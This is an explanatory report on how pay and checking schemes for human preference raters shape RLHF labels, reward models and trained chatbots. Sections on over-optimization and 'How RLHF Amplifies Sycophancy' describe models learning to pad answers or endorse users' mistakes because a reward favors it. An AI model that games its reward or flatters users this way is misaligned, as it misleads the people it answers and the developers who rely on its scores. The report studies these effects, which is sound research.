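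Suppose 30% of a rater's tasks are obvious at a glance, the other 70% need careful checking, and the vendor takes its gold items only from the obvious ones. A rater who skims everything might get 95% of the obvious tasks right and 50% of the others. This rater would pass the 20-item test 99.7% of the time but be right on only 63.5% of the work. The rater doesn't need to know which items are gold, because skimming is usually enough to get them right. Liu and colleagues' model leaves out this problem because it uses a single attention rate per rater for easy and hard tasks alike.

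A reward model used to choose gold items may have learned from earlier raters' labels to prefer long answers, and may be very confident about some pairs for that reason. Unless the experts who review the selection notice, the vendor will mark down raters who correctly choose the shorter answer. Raters who ask a chatbot for the answer would probably do well on gold items chosen this way, since an item that is easy for one AI model is likely to be easy for another.

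Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study a similar problem, in which the company itself shows workers an AI's suggested answer. If the suggestion is right 98% of the time, a worker who accepts every one will almost never score below 16 out of 20, and will get all 20 right 67% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. With a simple bonus per correct answer and workers who don't mind risk, that amount grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the lower bound on pay.

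One proposal is to add tasks on which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong and pay workers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and each carries a $2 bonus, a worker who corrects them all earns an average of ten cents a task in bonuses, however accurate the AI is on the rest. When workers use their own chatbot, the company can't plant errors in the chatbot's suggestions and has to look for tasks that chatbots get wrong. Yin and colleagues warn that such tasks may not be typical of the work.

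A vendor could use a similar idea to make hard gold items for comparisons. It could take a correct answer to a medical question, plant one serious mistake in a copy, and ask raters which version is better. The vendor would know the right choice without relying on a reward model's confidence, and raters would have to read closely to find the mistake. Someone with medical knowledge would have to write it, and the test would cover only the kinds of mistake that person thought of.

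Gold items work only when one answer is wrong. If careful people disagree about which of two accurate answers is more tactful, the vendor can't plant a mistake or test raters against a fixed answer, so it has to compare their choices with other people's or with their own earlier ones.

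## Does paying raters for agreeing with each other work better?

A vendor that can't write gold items for a task can still give the task to two raters and pay them when they agree. This requires one extra rating per checked task, but no answer key or expert. Pairing raters at random also prevents them from studying the habits of a single reviewer. Researchers have studied this idea, called peer prediction, for two decades. They look for a payment rule under which a rater earns the most by working carefully and honestly, provided that the other raters do too.

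### Simple agreement

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays both raters when their answers match and pays nothing otherwise. In 2004, von Ahn and Dabbish used it in a computer game that collected labels for images, in which two players scored points by typing the same description. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives an example of how the rule can discourage specific answers. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because a stranger probably won't know the species. The specialist with a non-specialist reviewer had the same problem.

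Raters can also match without looking at the task. If everyone else always clicks on the left-hand answer, a rater who wants to match should click on it too. Economists call this an equilibrium because no rater can gain by being the only one to change. Honest reporting can also be an equilibrium, but it may pay less under output agreement.

### Discounting agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a correction for tasks with two possible answers. The vendor takes one pair that both raters judged, and one other pair from each rater's work. The raters gain a point if they made the same choice on the shared pair, and lose a point if their choices on the two different pairs match. They can't tell in advance which pairs will count for which purpose. On average,

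score = P(same choice on a shared pair) − P(same choice on two different pairs)

Suppose two careful raters agree on 73% of pairs, as InstructGPT's screened raters did. The software shuffles the answers, so the better answer appears on the left in half of the pairs, and so does the longer one.

| What both raters do | Match on a shared pair | Match on two different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
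| Read carefully | 73% | 50% | 0.23 |
| Always click on the left | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Under output agreement, raters would earn more by always clicking on the left than by reading the answers. The correction cancels that advantage, because raters who always click on the left match just as often on unrelated pairs. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that two raters can't earn more than they would by working honestly, as long as their own judgment is the only information they have about each pair. Raters who can also see which answer is longer don't meet that condition, and in this example they earn more than twice as much by using length.

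The correction can also fail on rating scales. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, note that a grader who gives an essay a one out of five can expect a colleague to give it a one or a two. Both graders can earn more by reporting every two as a one. The researchers examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave each other's work. The condition that makes the simple correction safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more.

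The Correlated Agreement rule counts two grades as a match if one makes the other more likely than usual. A one and a two can then match, so graders gain nothing by reporting both as the same grade. Graders who ignore the work still score zero on average.

The payment rule needs a further change when several comparisons involve the same answers, because one result then helps to predict the next. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a rule for this case in *Carrot and Stick*. Suppose X, Y and Z are answers to the same prompt, and a rater prefers X to Y. That choice suggests that X is strong and Y is weak, so the rater gets a bonus if a second rater prefers Z to Y and a penalty if a third prefers Z to X. Honesty pays best if everyone follows the same strategy, again assuming that raters have only their own judgment to go on. But ranking by length is perfectly consistent, so raters who all did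 it could earn more than careful raters who sometimes disagreed.

Even without such shortcuts, the reward for care may be small. Shnayder and Parkes simulated several of these rules using three million grades from online students in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* (2016). Effort raised a grader's reward relatively little under any of the rules, because graders often disagreed. In the table's example, careful raters' score would fall from 0.23 to 0.13 if they agreed only 63% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed.

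### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person two questions. A rater would say which answer is better, and then predict what share of the other raters will choose each one. The rater's choice earns

score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric one. If 30% of raters prefer the shorter answer and the average prediction was 20%, each of them scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or 0.41. The other 70%, whose choice the group expected to get 80%, score −0.13. Accurate predictions earn a separate reward.

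The truth serum relies on the tendency of people who hold an opinion to think it is more common than other people do. So a rater who likes the shorter answer should expect the group to underestimate its support, which makes the honest choice seem likely to score best. Output agreement would have rewarded the same rater for siding with the majority. The truth serum could therefore suit labels that are meant to show how opinion divides. However, it needs many raters on each question to accurately measure the share who choose each answer, and even NVIDIA's public dataset had only three to five per comparison. Like the other rules, it has equilibria in which people ignore the question and earn at least as much as they would by being honest.

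### Why reports alone can't show who read the answers

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that a better formula for rewarding agreement can't fully solve the problem of surface cues. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays. A student can read an essay closely or judge it by cues such as length and grammatical mistakes. To keep the analysis simple, they assume that the cue takes no effort to check, looks the same to everyone and is unrelated to quality.

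Under any payment rule that uses only the raters' reports and doesn't require the vendor to know beforehand what pattern careful judgments will form, raters can all be better off following a cue than reading carefully. Suppose careful reports earn $1 a task under one of these rules. If following the cue on another batch of tasks happens to produce reports with the same statistical pattern, including the same rate of agreement, those reports also earn $1 a task. If careful reading is as unpleasant as losing 40 cents, careful raters end up with the equivalent of 60 cents, while raters who follow the cue keep the full dollar.

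The proof shows that each rule fails in some circumstances, so none can guarantee that honest work pays best. It could still pay best where raters disagree about the cue. Length is a worse case than the one in the proof, because raters who judge by it agree almost perfectly. They don't need to conspire, since each rater only has to expect the others to do the same.

The proof doesn't apply if the vendor can observe the cue itself. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to do this when the cue is a chatbot's answer. The vendor has a chatbot judge the same pairs, groups the pairs by which answer it chose, and calculates the corrected score within each group. In the group where the chatbot chose the left-hand answer, raters who copied it will match as often on two different pairs as on the same pair, so they score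 about zero. Careful raters still score above zero if they agree with each other more often than the chatbot's choices alone would explain.

In tests with two sets of subjective labels and five language models, human answers were more strongly related to each other than the chatbots' answers were, after the researchers controlled for the vendor's own sample from the same model. This difference is enough to catch raters who copy a chatbot on some tasks and work honestly on the rest. It may not be enough to catch a rater who judges each pair and then decides whether to report that judgment or the chatbot's.

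The same adjustment should work for length, which a program can measure. If the vendor looked only at pairs where the longer answer was on the left, raters who went by length would always pick the same side. They would then match on different pairs too, and their score would fall from 0.50 to zero. But the vendor has to think of each cue first, and raters may switch to another, such as a confident tone.

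### A few trusted checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown then ask what a vendor should do if it has access to a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant in the case of essays. In the simplest scheme, the evaluator judges a random share of tasks, p, and the rater's pay on those depends on agreeing with the evaluator. The rater gets a fixed sum for every other task, whatever anyone else reported. Careful work pays once p reaches

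p = c / G

where c is the cost of the effort and G is how much more a checked task pays, on average, to a careful rater than to one who follows the cue. If the effort costs 10 cents and G is $1, the vendor needs to check 10% of tasks.

The alternative is a hybrid, which uses the same checks but pays for peer agreement on the other tasks. It can need more checks, even though it draws on more information. If everyone else judges by length, a rater who starts reading will match them less often, so the checks have to make up for lost agreement pay as well as the effort of reading. If the rater loses 30 cents in agreement pay on each unchecked task, the vendor must check 31% of tasks to persuade the rater to read.

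A less ambitious hybrid would still let raters all go by length, but would pay them all more if they all worked honestly. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that even this takes at least as many checks as the flat-pay scheme, for all the existing peer rules they consider. Flat pay also gives a stronger guarantee, since careful work pays best whatever the other raters do. Their comparison counts only checks and treats the rewards as free, which makes sense for course grades. A vendor paying cash would also have to compare total pay.

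The result depends on the evaluator being "unbiased (but noisy)", meaning that their mistakes don't favor any cue. The table shows what happens with three evaluators when a careful rater picks the better answer 80% of the time and the longer answer is better in half the pairs.

| Trusted evaluator | Careful rater matches | Rater who picks the longer answer matches |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 74% | 50% |
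| Right 70% of the time | 62% | 50% |
| Picks the longer answer 80% of the time | 50% | 80% |

When the evaluator's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the advantage of reading halves from 24 points to 12, and the vendor can compensate by checking twice as many tasks. More checks can't correct for an evaluator who favors length, however. The theorem therefore supports occasional checks by someone with the time and knowledge to judge well, but not audits by a reviewer who skims.

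### What people did in experiments

*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested 14 social and financial schemes on workers hired online to analyze content. Two schemes improved accuracy most: a penalty for disagreeing with other workers, and the Bayesian truth serum. Both combined money with a reason to think about what others would answer. The other schemes generally had weak effects, and accuracy varied considerably with task difficulty.

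A larger experiment found that peer payments made people less honest. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers play children collecting Halloween candy. Each player secretly received M&M's or gummy bears from the same house, then told a clown which kind it was. The players' claims determined their rewards, and each player was paid their average reward as a bonus. In the first version, groups of three played 20 rounds. They could expect 91 cents a round if everyone was honest, and $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. The share of games in which all three players used that strategy rose from 8% to about 46%, while only about 5% ended with everyone honest.

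The researchers then tried to make coordination harder. When matching on either candy paid the same, players settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common, in 36% of games. In a four-player version, identical claims paid each player only 15 cents, while honesty paid an expected 50 cents. Fewer than 2% of those games ended with everyone claiming the same candy, but none ended with everyone honest. Other workers played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds were honest throughout.

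The game made honesty unusually easy, because players only had to report a candy they could see. They could also watch the others' claims from round to round, and they knew from the instructions that they could claim either candy. None of the payment rules used Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that no one told the players about the honest equilibrium, although a real surveyor would have reason to encourage honesty.

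In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tested the truth serum in a registered report, a study whose plan reviewers accept before the researchers collect the data. They asked 706 people in the UK for their views on seven questions, including the morality of torture and whether people have free choice. One group read that an algorithm from MIT researchers would score their answers for truthfulness and that the top third would get a £1 bonus. Their answers didn't differ significantly from those of people on ordinary pay for any question, though one result missed the cut-off for significance by less than 0.00001. An earlier study by Schoenegger had found differences on four of the same questions.

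This study tested whether answers changed, since opinions about torture have no correct answers to check against. Most people taking an anonymous survey have little reason to lie about such views, so the truth serum may have had little dishonesty to correct. The researchers also warn that their sample could have missed small effects.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 peer-based payment rules and found the evidence that they improve honesty "limited and generally weak". In most tests of the truth serum, researchers don't explain the scoring to participants and only assure them that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and counts the 2011 experiment as an example. The assurance improves accuracy slightly but fairly reliably. In a 2013 study by Weaver and Prelec, people who were paid for each name they said they recognized claimed to know many that the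 researchers had made up. Assuring them that honesty paid removed almost all of the exaggeration. Such an assurance might work with any scoring formula, at least until people stopped believing it.

Two other experiments in Lehmann's review are more encouraging about the payments themselves. In one, people guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the real one. Before guessing, they could do an extra task to draw a marble from the real box. The researchers explained the payments in full. People whose pay depended on each other's guesses did the extra task more often than people on flat pay, but less often than people whose pay depended on the right answer.

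Karger and colleagues (2021) assigned 1,284 people to different pay schemes for making forecasts. People rewarded for predicting what a separate group of expert forecasters would say were more accurate than people on flat pay, and about as accurate as people rewarded for being right. They had little to gain by guessing at the experts' biases, because the experts' forecasts were probably close to the truth. A rater with a careful reviewer likewise has little to gain by guessing at the reviewer's biases.

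### Why the results differ

Flat pay did best in the candy game, where honesty took no effort. In the marble experiment, gathering information took effort, and flat pay gave people no reason to do it. Raters are more like the people in the marble experiment, since checking takes time and attention. But like the candy players, they do similar tasks repeatedly, and they can learn which answers match other raters' if the vendor shows them their scores. Peer payments could therefore make new raters more careful at first, then reward them for settling on a shared cue. None of these experiments followed paid AI raters for long enough to find out.

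Some of the theory's assumptions would also fail at a vendor. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, note that the usual guarantees cover only people who value each extra point equally. A rater just above the cut-off for suspension doesn't, and may prefer a safe score to a riskier one with a higher average. They found no existing peer rule that naturally keeps its guarantee for such people without strong assumptions, but they designed one that does when there are two possible answers. Many of the proofs also assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how others will judge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer scoring to language models, calls this unrealistic, and it is hardly more plausible for raters spread across several countries.

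Peer scores also work better when the other raters are already careful. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) measures how many trusted checks a peer score is worth. In its simulations, peer scores were worth little when everyone made little effort, because each person's score depended on colleagues' careless reports, and much more when effort was high. A vendor whose raters already skim would probably need trusted checks to make them careful again before peer scores could help keep them that way.

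## How do rating errors pass into the trained model?

Developers rarely act on a single rater's label. They pool thousands of labels and hope that one person's mistakes will cancel out another's. Whether they do depends on how raters choose a label when they haven't read what they are rating.

Take a pair in which the better answer is also the shorter one. Suppose careful raters prefer it 70% of the time, and the attention rate is 60%. If raters toss a coin on the other 40% of tasks, the better answer's share of the labels is

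0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62

If they pick the longer answer whenever they aren't paying attention, its share is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.42

The table shows how often a majority of independent raters would choose the better answer.

| Number of raters | Inattentive raters toss a coin | Inattentive raters pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 42% |
| 5 | 72% | 35% |
| 25 | 89% | 21% |
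| 101 | 99% | 5% |

If inattentive raters guess at random, a developer needs more raters, but a large enough group still nearly always chooses the better answer. If they share a shortcut that favors the worse answer, adding raters makes the wrong verdict more likely. A large group would then reliably choose the better answer only if the attention rate exceeded 71%.

The same shortcut helps when the better answer is longer, and that answer then gets 82% of the labels. If length has nothing to do with quality, the better answer will be longer in half the pairs, so 62% of all labels will be right, the average of 42% and 82%. Raters who toss coins are right equally often, so a developer who knew only that 62% of its labels were right couldn't tell whether its raters were tossing coins or going by length.

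### What the reward model learns

The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a gap between two reward scores into a probability, also works in reverse. If a share P of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the reward model fits the labels best when

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Careful raters, who prefer the better answer 70% of the time, would give it a lead of 0.85 points. Coin tossing reduces the lead to 0.49, but the better answer stays ahead whatever its length.

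With the length shortcut, the better answer trails by 0.32 points when it is shorter and leads by 1.52 when it is longer. A reward model can match both figures by adding 0.60 points for the better answer and 0.92 for the longer one, since 0.60 − 0.92 = −0.32 and 0.60 + 0.92 = 1.52. Such a model has learned to weight length about one and a half times as heavily as quality.

So random carelessness mainly flattens the reward, while a shortcut that raters share adds a bonus for a surface cue. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the first effect in a simplified setting, where the features of answers follow a bell curve. Randomly flipped labels don't bias the relative weight that training gives to each feature, though they distort the overall scale. Because of the flattening, the developer in the example would need roughly three times as many labels to be equally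 sure which answer was better.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a more general account of which errors survive. They study a "student" model that learns from several imperfect supervisors, and prove for a simple class of learners that the student inherits only the errors it can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors are equally inaccurate in two cases, but the student's error is twice as large in one of them. A language model can easily represent length, so it can inherit rating errors that depend on the length of a response, but not those made by tossing a coin, because nothing in the text predicts them.

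### How training enlarges a small bonus

The developer then uses the reward model to choose or shape the chatbot's answers. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the chatbot writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward.

Suppose 45% of a chatbot's answers are short and good, 45% are short and weak, and 10% are weak and padded to make them long. The reward model trained on coin-tossing raters gives the good answers 0.49 points and the rest zero. The reward model trained on raters who go by length gives the padded answers 0.92, the good ones 0.60 and the short, weak ones zero.

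| Answers written per prompt | Good answer chosen, coin-tossing raters | Good answer chosen, raters who go by length | Padded answer chosen, raters who go by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2 | 70% | 61% | 19% |
| 4 | 91% | 62% | 34% |
| 8 | 99% | 43% | 57% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 19% | 81% |

With the length bonus, picking the highest-scoring answer from a small batch improves quality by weeding out short, weak answers. As the batch grows, quality falls because the batch is more likely to contain a padded answer, which is always chosen. The reward of the chosen answer keeps rising, so a developer who tracked only the reward would miss the decline.

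The bonus does no harm here if it is below 0.60, since the good answers then outrank the padded ones. In real data, quality gaps vary, and even a small bonus can decide the close cases. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train popular reward models. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, human raters preferred it 65.5% of the time. Reward models trained on the full dataset preferred the list version in 89.5% of test pairs that differed mainly in formatting. Part of the reason may be that a reward model with even a slight bonus for formatting gives the formatted answer the higher score every time two answers are otherwise equal. People also tended to prefer the list versions in those test pairs, so the 89.5% isn't all error. The mismatch was worse for jargon and vagueness, where the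 reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

Reinforcement learning enlarges a bonus in a similar way. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has strength λ, ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A bonus of b points therefore multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(b/λ).

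Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this formula to follow a small bias through training. They hypothesize, without data, that raters under emotional strain may favor answers that validate the user's feelings. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, whose preference shifts by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the validating answer. The reward gap is only 0.12 points, but if λ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the validating answer by 3.3. Two answers that were equally likely before training end up at 77% to 23%. If rushed raters slightly preferred longer answers, training would amplify that preference in the same way.

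Flattened rewards act like a stronger penalty, because the chatbot gains less by moving toward better answers. A developer can compensate by lowering λ, the weight on the penalty, but if the labels contain a shared bias, this also makes the bias more visible in the chatbot's answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version for any trait an answer may have. Under best-of-n, the share of chosen answers with the trait changes by

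n × Cov(trait, U^(n−1))

where the trait is 1 if an answer has it and 0 if not, and U is the share of the chatbot's answers that score no higher. When n is large, U^(n−1) is close to zero for all but the top-scoring answers. So a trait spreads if it is unusually common at the very top, even if most answers with the trait score badly.

They tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30% to 40% of questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. Best-of-n made a chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest. The experiment began with finished reward models, so it supports the claim about amplification but doesn't trace the bias to particular raters.

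### Over-optimization without careless raters

Researchers call it over-optimization when a chatbot's reward keeps rising while its real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. Under best-of-n, the gold score of the chosen answers followed

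gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the chatbot's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and then falls.

The gold model always labeled the answer it scored higher as the winner, so these labels contained no careless mistakes. The smaller reward models still made errors because they had limited data and capacity. Perfect ratings would therefore not prevent over-optimization, although larger reward models and more labels reduced it.

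Gao, Schulman and Hilton also worked out what happens if a reward equals the true quality plus independent noise. When both follow a bell curve, the expected gain in true quality is the gain in reward multiplied by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If true quality and rating error have equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, so true quality never falls as the reward rises. The observed decline must have had another cause, such as noise with more extreme values or errors tied to features of the answers, like a bonus for length.

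Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labeled comparisons. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. The pattern held when they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them, mostly on close pairs and without favoring any surface cue.

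### Why agreement can rise as accuracy falls

A developer might try to spot a shared shortcut by checking whether raters agree. The table uses the same raters as before and again assumes that the longer answer is better in half the pairs.

| Raters | Choose the better answer | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Always read carefully | 70% | 58% |
| Read 60% of the time, otherwise toss a coin | 62% | 53% |
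| Read 60% of the time, otherwise pick the longer answer | 62% | 61% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 50% | 100% |

Raters agree less when they choose at random, so measuring agreement detects this kind of carelessness. But raters who sometimes judge by length agree with each other more often than fully careful raters do, and are right less often. Kappa, a common statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, doesn't solve this problem, for the same reason Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction didn't.

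When raters all predict the same reviewer's choices, the labels look reliable, but the reward model learns that reviewer's mistakes and loses the information in dissent. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A by 95% to 5% on one prompt and by 55% to 45% on another. Trained on their honest labels, the reward model would score A higher by 2.94 points on the first prompt and 0.20 on the second. If the reviewer prefers A both times and every rater predicts this, the labels are unanimous on both prompts, and the reward model cannot learn that the second choice was nearly even.

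Li and Cai show why no statistic computed from the supervisors' labels alone can fully correct an error that all the supervisors share. Comparing the supervisors shows how each one departs from the group, but not where the whole group is wrong. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors give the same labels in both, but the right decision about whom to trust is reversed. A developer needs at least some labels from outside the group to tell the cases apart.

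Shared working conditions can also make a dataset look more informative than it is. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation is an assumption, since no one has measured it among raters who produce preference labels.

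Raters can also agree on something other than which answer is better. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), three annotators re-judged 160 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset. Unlike the original raters, they could say that both answers were good or both were bad. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was higher on the comparisons about harmlessness than on those about helpfulness, possibly because they so often agreed that both answers were bad. Agreement of that kind doesn't help train a reward model to score one answer above the other.

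### What happens when researchers add errors on purpose

Experiments that deliberately corrupt labels can separate the two kinds of error, but most have tested only the random kind. The best-known early example is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), in which Gao, Alon and Metzler trained small language models to summarize posts and hold conversations. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. A larger model supplied the correct labels. The researchers then corrupted these by reversing labels at random, by introducing mistakes mostly on pairs of answers with close scores, or by adding independent errors to each answer's score.

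Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong. Raters would produce that error rate if they read one task in ten, judged those without mistakes and tossed a coin on the rest. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the trained model's win rate against the untrained model by less than ten points, but above 40% the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30. The three kinds of label noise did similar harm, and the researchers concluded that the amount of noise matters more than its type. But none of the three favored a surface cue, so the experiment can't support that conclusion for errors caused by shortcuts that raters share.

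*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) suggests that whether a model learns the errors in its training labels depends partly on where those errors fall. The paper compared several sets of labels for ordinary classification tasks, all with the same error rate but with the errors placed differently. Results varied widely between the sets. When the errors were random, the trained model often kept improving and didn't learn them. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, the model learned them much faster. However, the labels weren't preferences, and the errors depended on the length of the question, not of an answer.

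Another of their tests resembles the situation of a rater who knows the reviewer's verdict. They added a sentence to each prompt saying whether the weak supervisor thought the answer was correct. Without that sentence, a strong model trained on the supervisor's labels closed about 20% of the gap between the supervisor and a model trained on correct labels. With it, the strong model closed 0.2% of the gap, because it could fit the labels by copying the verdict.

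*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) provides the closest test for preference labels. It compares reversing labels at random with reversing them based on answer length. The artificial raters favored shorter answers, but the principle is the same. Dr.DPO, an existing method designed to withstand noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO once the length-dependent reversals reached 20%. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to fragile comparisons, lost accuracy more gradually.

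Rating noise described as "systematic" may not be biased in one direction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests "systematic shift" noise, in which a rater overstates or understates how much better one answer is. But its software moves each corrupted rating up or down with equal probability, so the errors don't push the reward model either way overall.

### What robust training can correct

The evidence gives developers good reason to tolerate a fair amount of random carelessness. They can also correct for it if they know how common it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the formula for a robust version of DPO. If a share ε of the labels is reversed at random, the corrected loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes, is

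[(1 − ε) × loss on the label as given − ε × loss on the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

In effect, this replaces the observed share of votes for an answer with

(observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Raters who toss a coin on 40% of tasks give the opposite of a careful rater's answer on half of those, so ε is 20%. In the opening example, the formula converts 62% to (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 70%, which is the share that careful raters would have produced.

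Raters who simply pick the longer answer on 40% of tasks also differ from careful judgments 20% of the time, averaged over pairs where the better answer is shorter and pairs where it is longer. When the better answer is shorter, the same correction changes the share of ratings that favor it from 42% to 37%, which is further from the true share. When the better answer is longer, the correction changes the share from 82% to an impossible 103%. The formula assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every pair, so it increases the bias toward longer answers as if it were a real preference partly hidden by random errors.

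The correction also breaks down as ε approaches 50%, where the labels carry no information. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) likewise assumes that fewer than half of the labels are reversed. Raters who judge by length can reverse half or more of the labels on pairs where length misleads them, even if most labels in the dataset are right. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that lets the chance of a reversal differ from pair to pair. That is closer to how raters behave, but training must then estimate which labels are wrong.

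Developers often don't know the noise rate. The textbook gives 5% to 20% as typical, while Gao, Alon and Metzler put the rate at 20% to 40%.

Filtering is the other common remedy. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept only the pairs where one answer was clearly better, which helped when mistakes fell mostly on close pairs or came from errors in the scores. It didn't help when labels were reversed at random, because clear pairs were as likely to be mislabeled as close ones. Their filter also used the model that had supplied the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't have.

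Yeh and colleagues checked the labels in Anthropic's dataset against eight public reward models. Over a quarter of the labels matched three or fewer of the eight. Some of the sampled labels contradicted all eight models and were also rejected by annotators, and the researchers attributed 64% of these conflicts to plain mislabeling. GPT-4 rated a chatbot trained on the cleaned data at least as good as one trained on the original data in 77% of comparisons. The gain seems real, but if the eight reward models and GPT-4 all favor long answers, this kind of cleaning could remove labels from the raters who resisted that bias.

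Even when the data isn't cleaned, reward models don't learn some of the bad labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model trained on the same Anthropic data and found that it still contradicted 26% of the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo, labeling the pairs separately, also tended to disagree with the human label where the reward model had disagreed both before and after that training. Random mistakes in many of those labels would explain this, but the two models could also share a bias that the raters lacked.

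Removing a shared cue is harder because the cue is often partly right. If the longer answer were better in 80% of pairs, the raters who sometimes go by length would be right 74% of the time, more often than the careful ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which balancing the training data for length weakened the link between reward and length, but also made the reward model less accurate and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. According to the paper, suppressing one bias can direct training toward another, such as favoring a confident tone or agreement with the user.

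A small set of trustworthy comparisons can help locate biased labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), researchers reversed 6.56% of the labels in a dataset to favor longer answers. They then tried to find the reversed labels by estimating how each label affected the reward model's performance on a separate set of comparisons. They had to design that set to be free of the bias, because comparisons labeled by people who also favored longer answers would have made the biased labels look helpful.

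## Is there direct evidence that rater incentives change how models behave?

A direct test would randomly assign raters from one pool to different terms of work. Half might earn an hourly wage with no time limit, while the other half get credit for at most five minutes a task. Both groups would judge the same pairs of answers. Researchers would then use the same method to train a chatbot on each group's labels, repeating the training several times because two runs on the same data can turn out differently. They would compare the chatbots by a standard that doesn't depend on the raters, such as how many of their medical answers are true. They could test the effect of audits in the same way, by scoring half of the raters against a reviewer who prefers long answers.

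No published study seems to have done this. Developers may have run something like it privately, since they can compare models trained on different vendors' labels, but they don't appear to have released any results. Cost is one likely reason, because researchers would have to buy every label at least twice. Liu and colleagues point to another difficulty when they call a model's performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy for any one annotator's effort". These problems make model performance a poor basis for paying individual raters, but they matter less when comparing two groups.

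Rater incentives can affect a chatbot's behavior only if they change the labels, the changed labels alter the model trained on them, and the altered model behaves differently. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but never all three together.

### Bonuses for accuracy

The experiments that varied pay measured its effect on labels, not on models trained with those labels, and they mostly tested bonuses for accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged items alone or with help from an AI, and some could earn a bonus for being right. The bonus didn't raise overall accuracy for either group, but it did make raters who worked alone more accurate on the items the AI got wrong. On those same items, raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict did worse than raters without help, even when both groups could earn the bonus.

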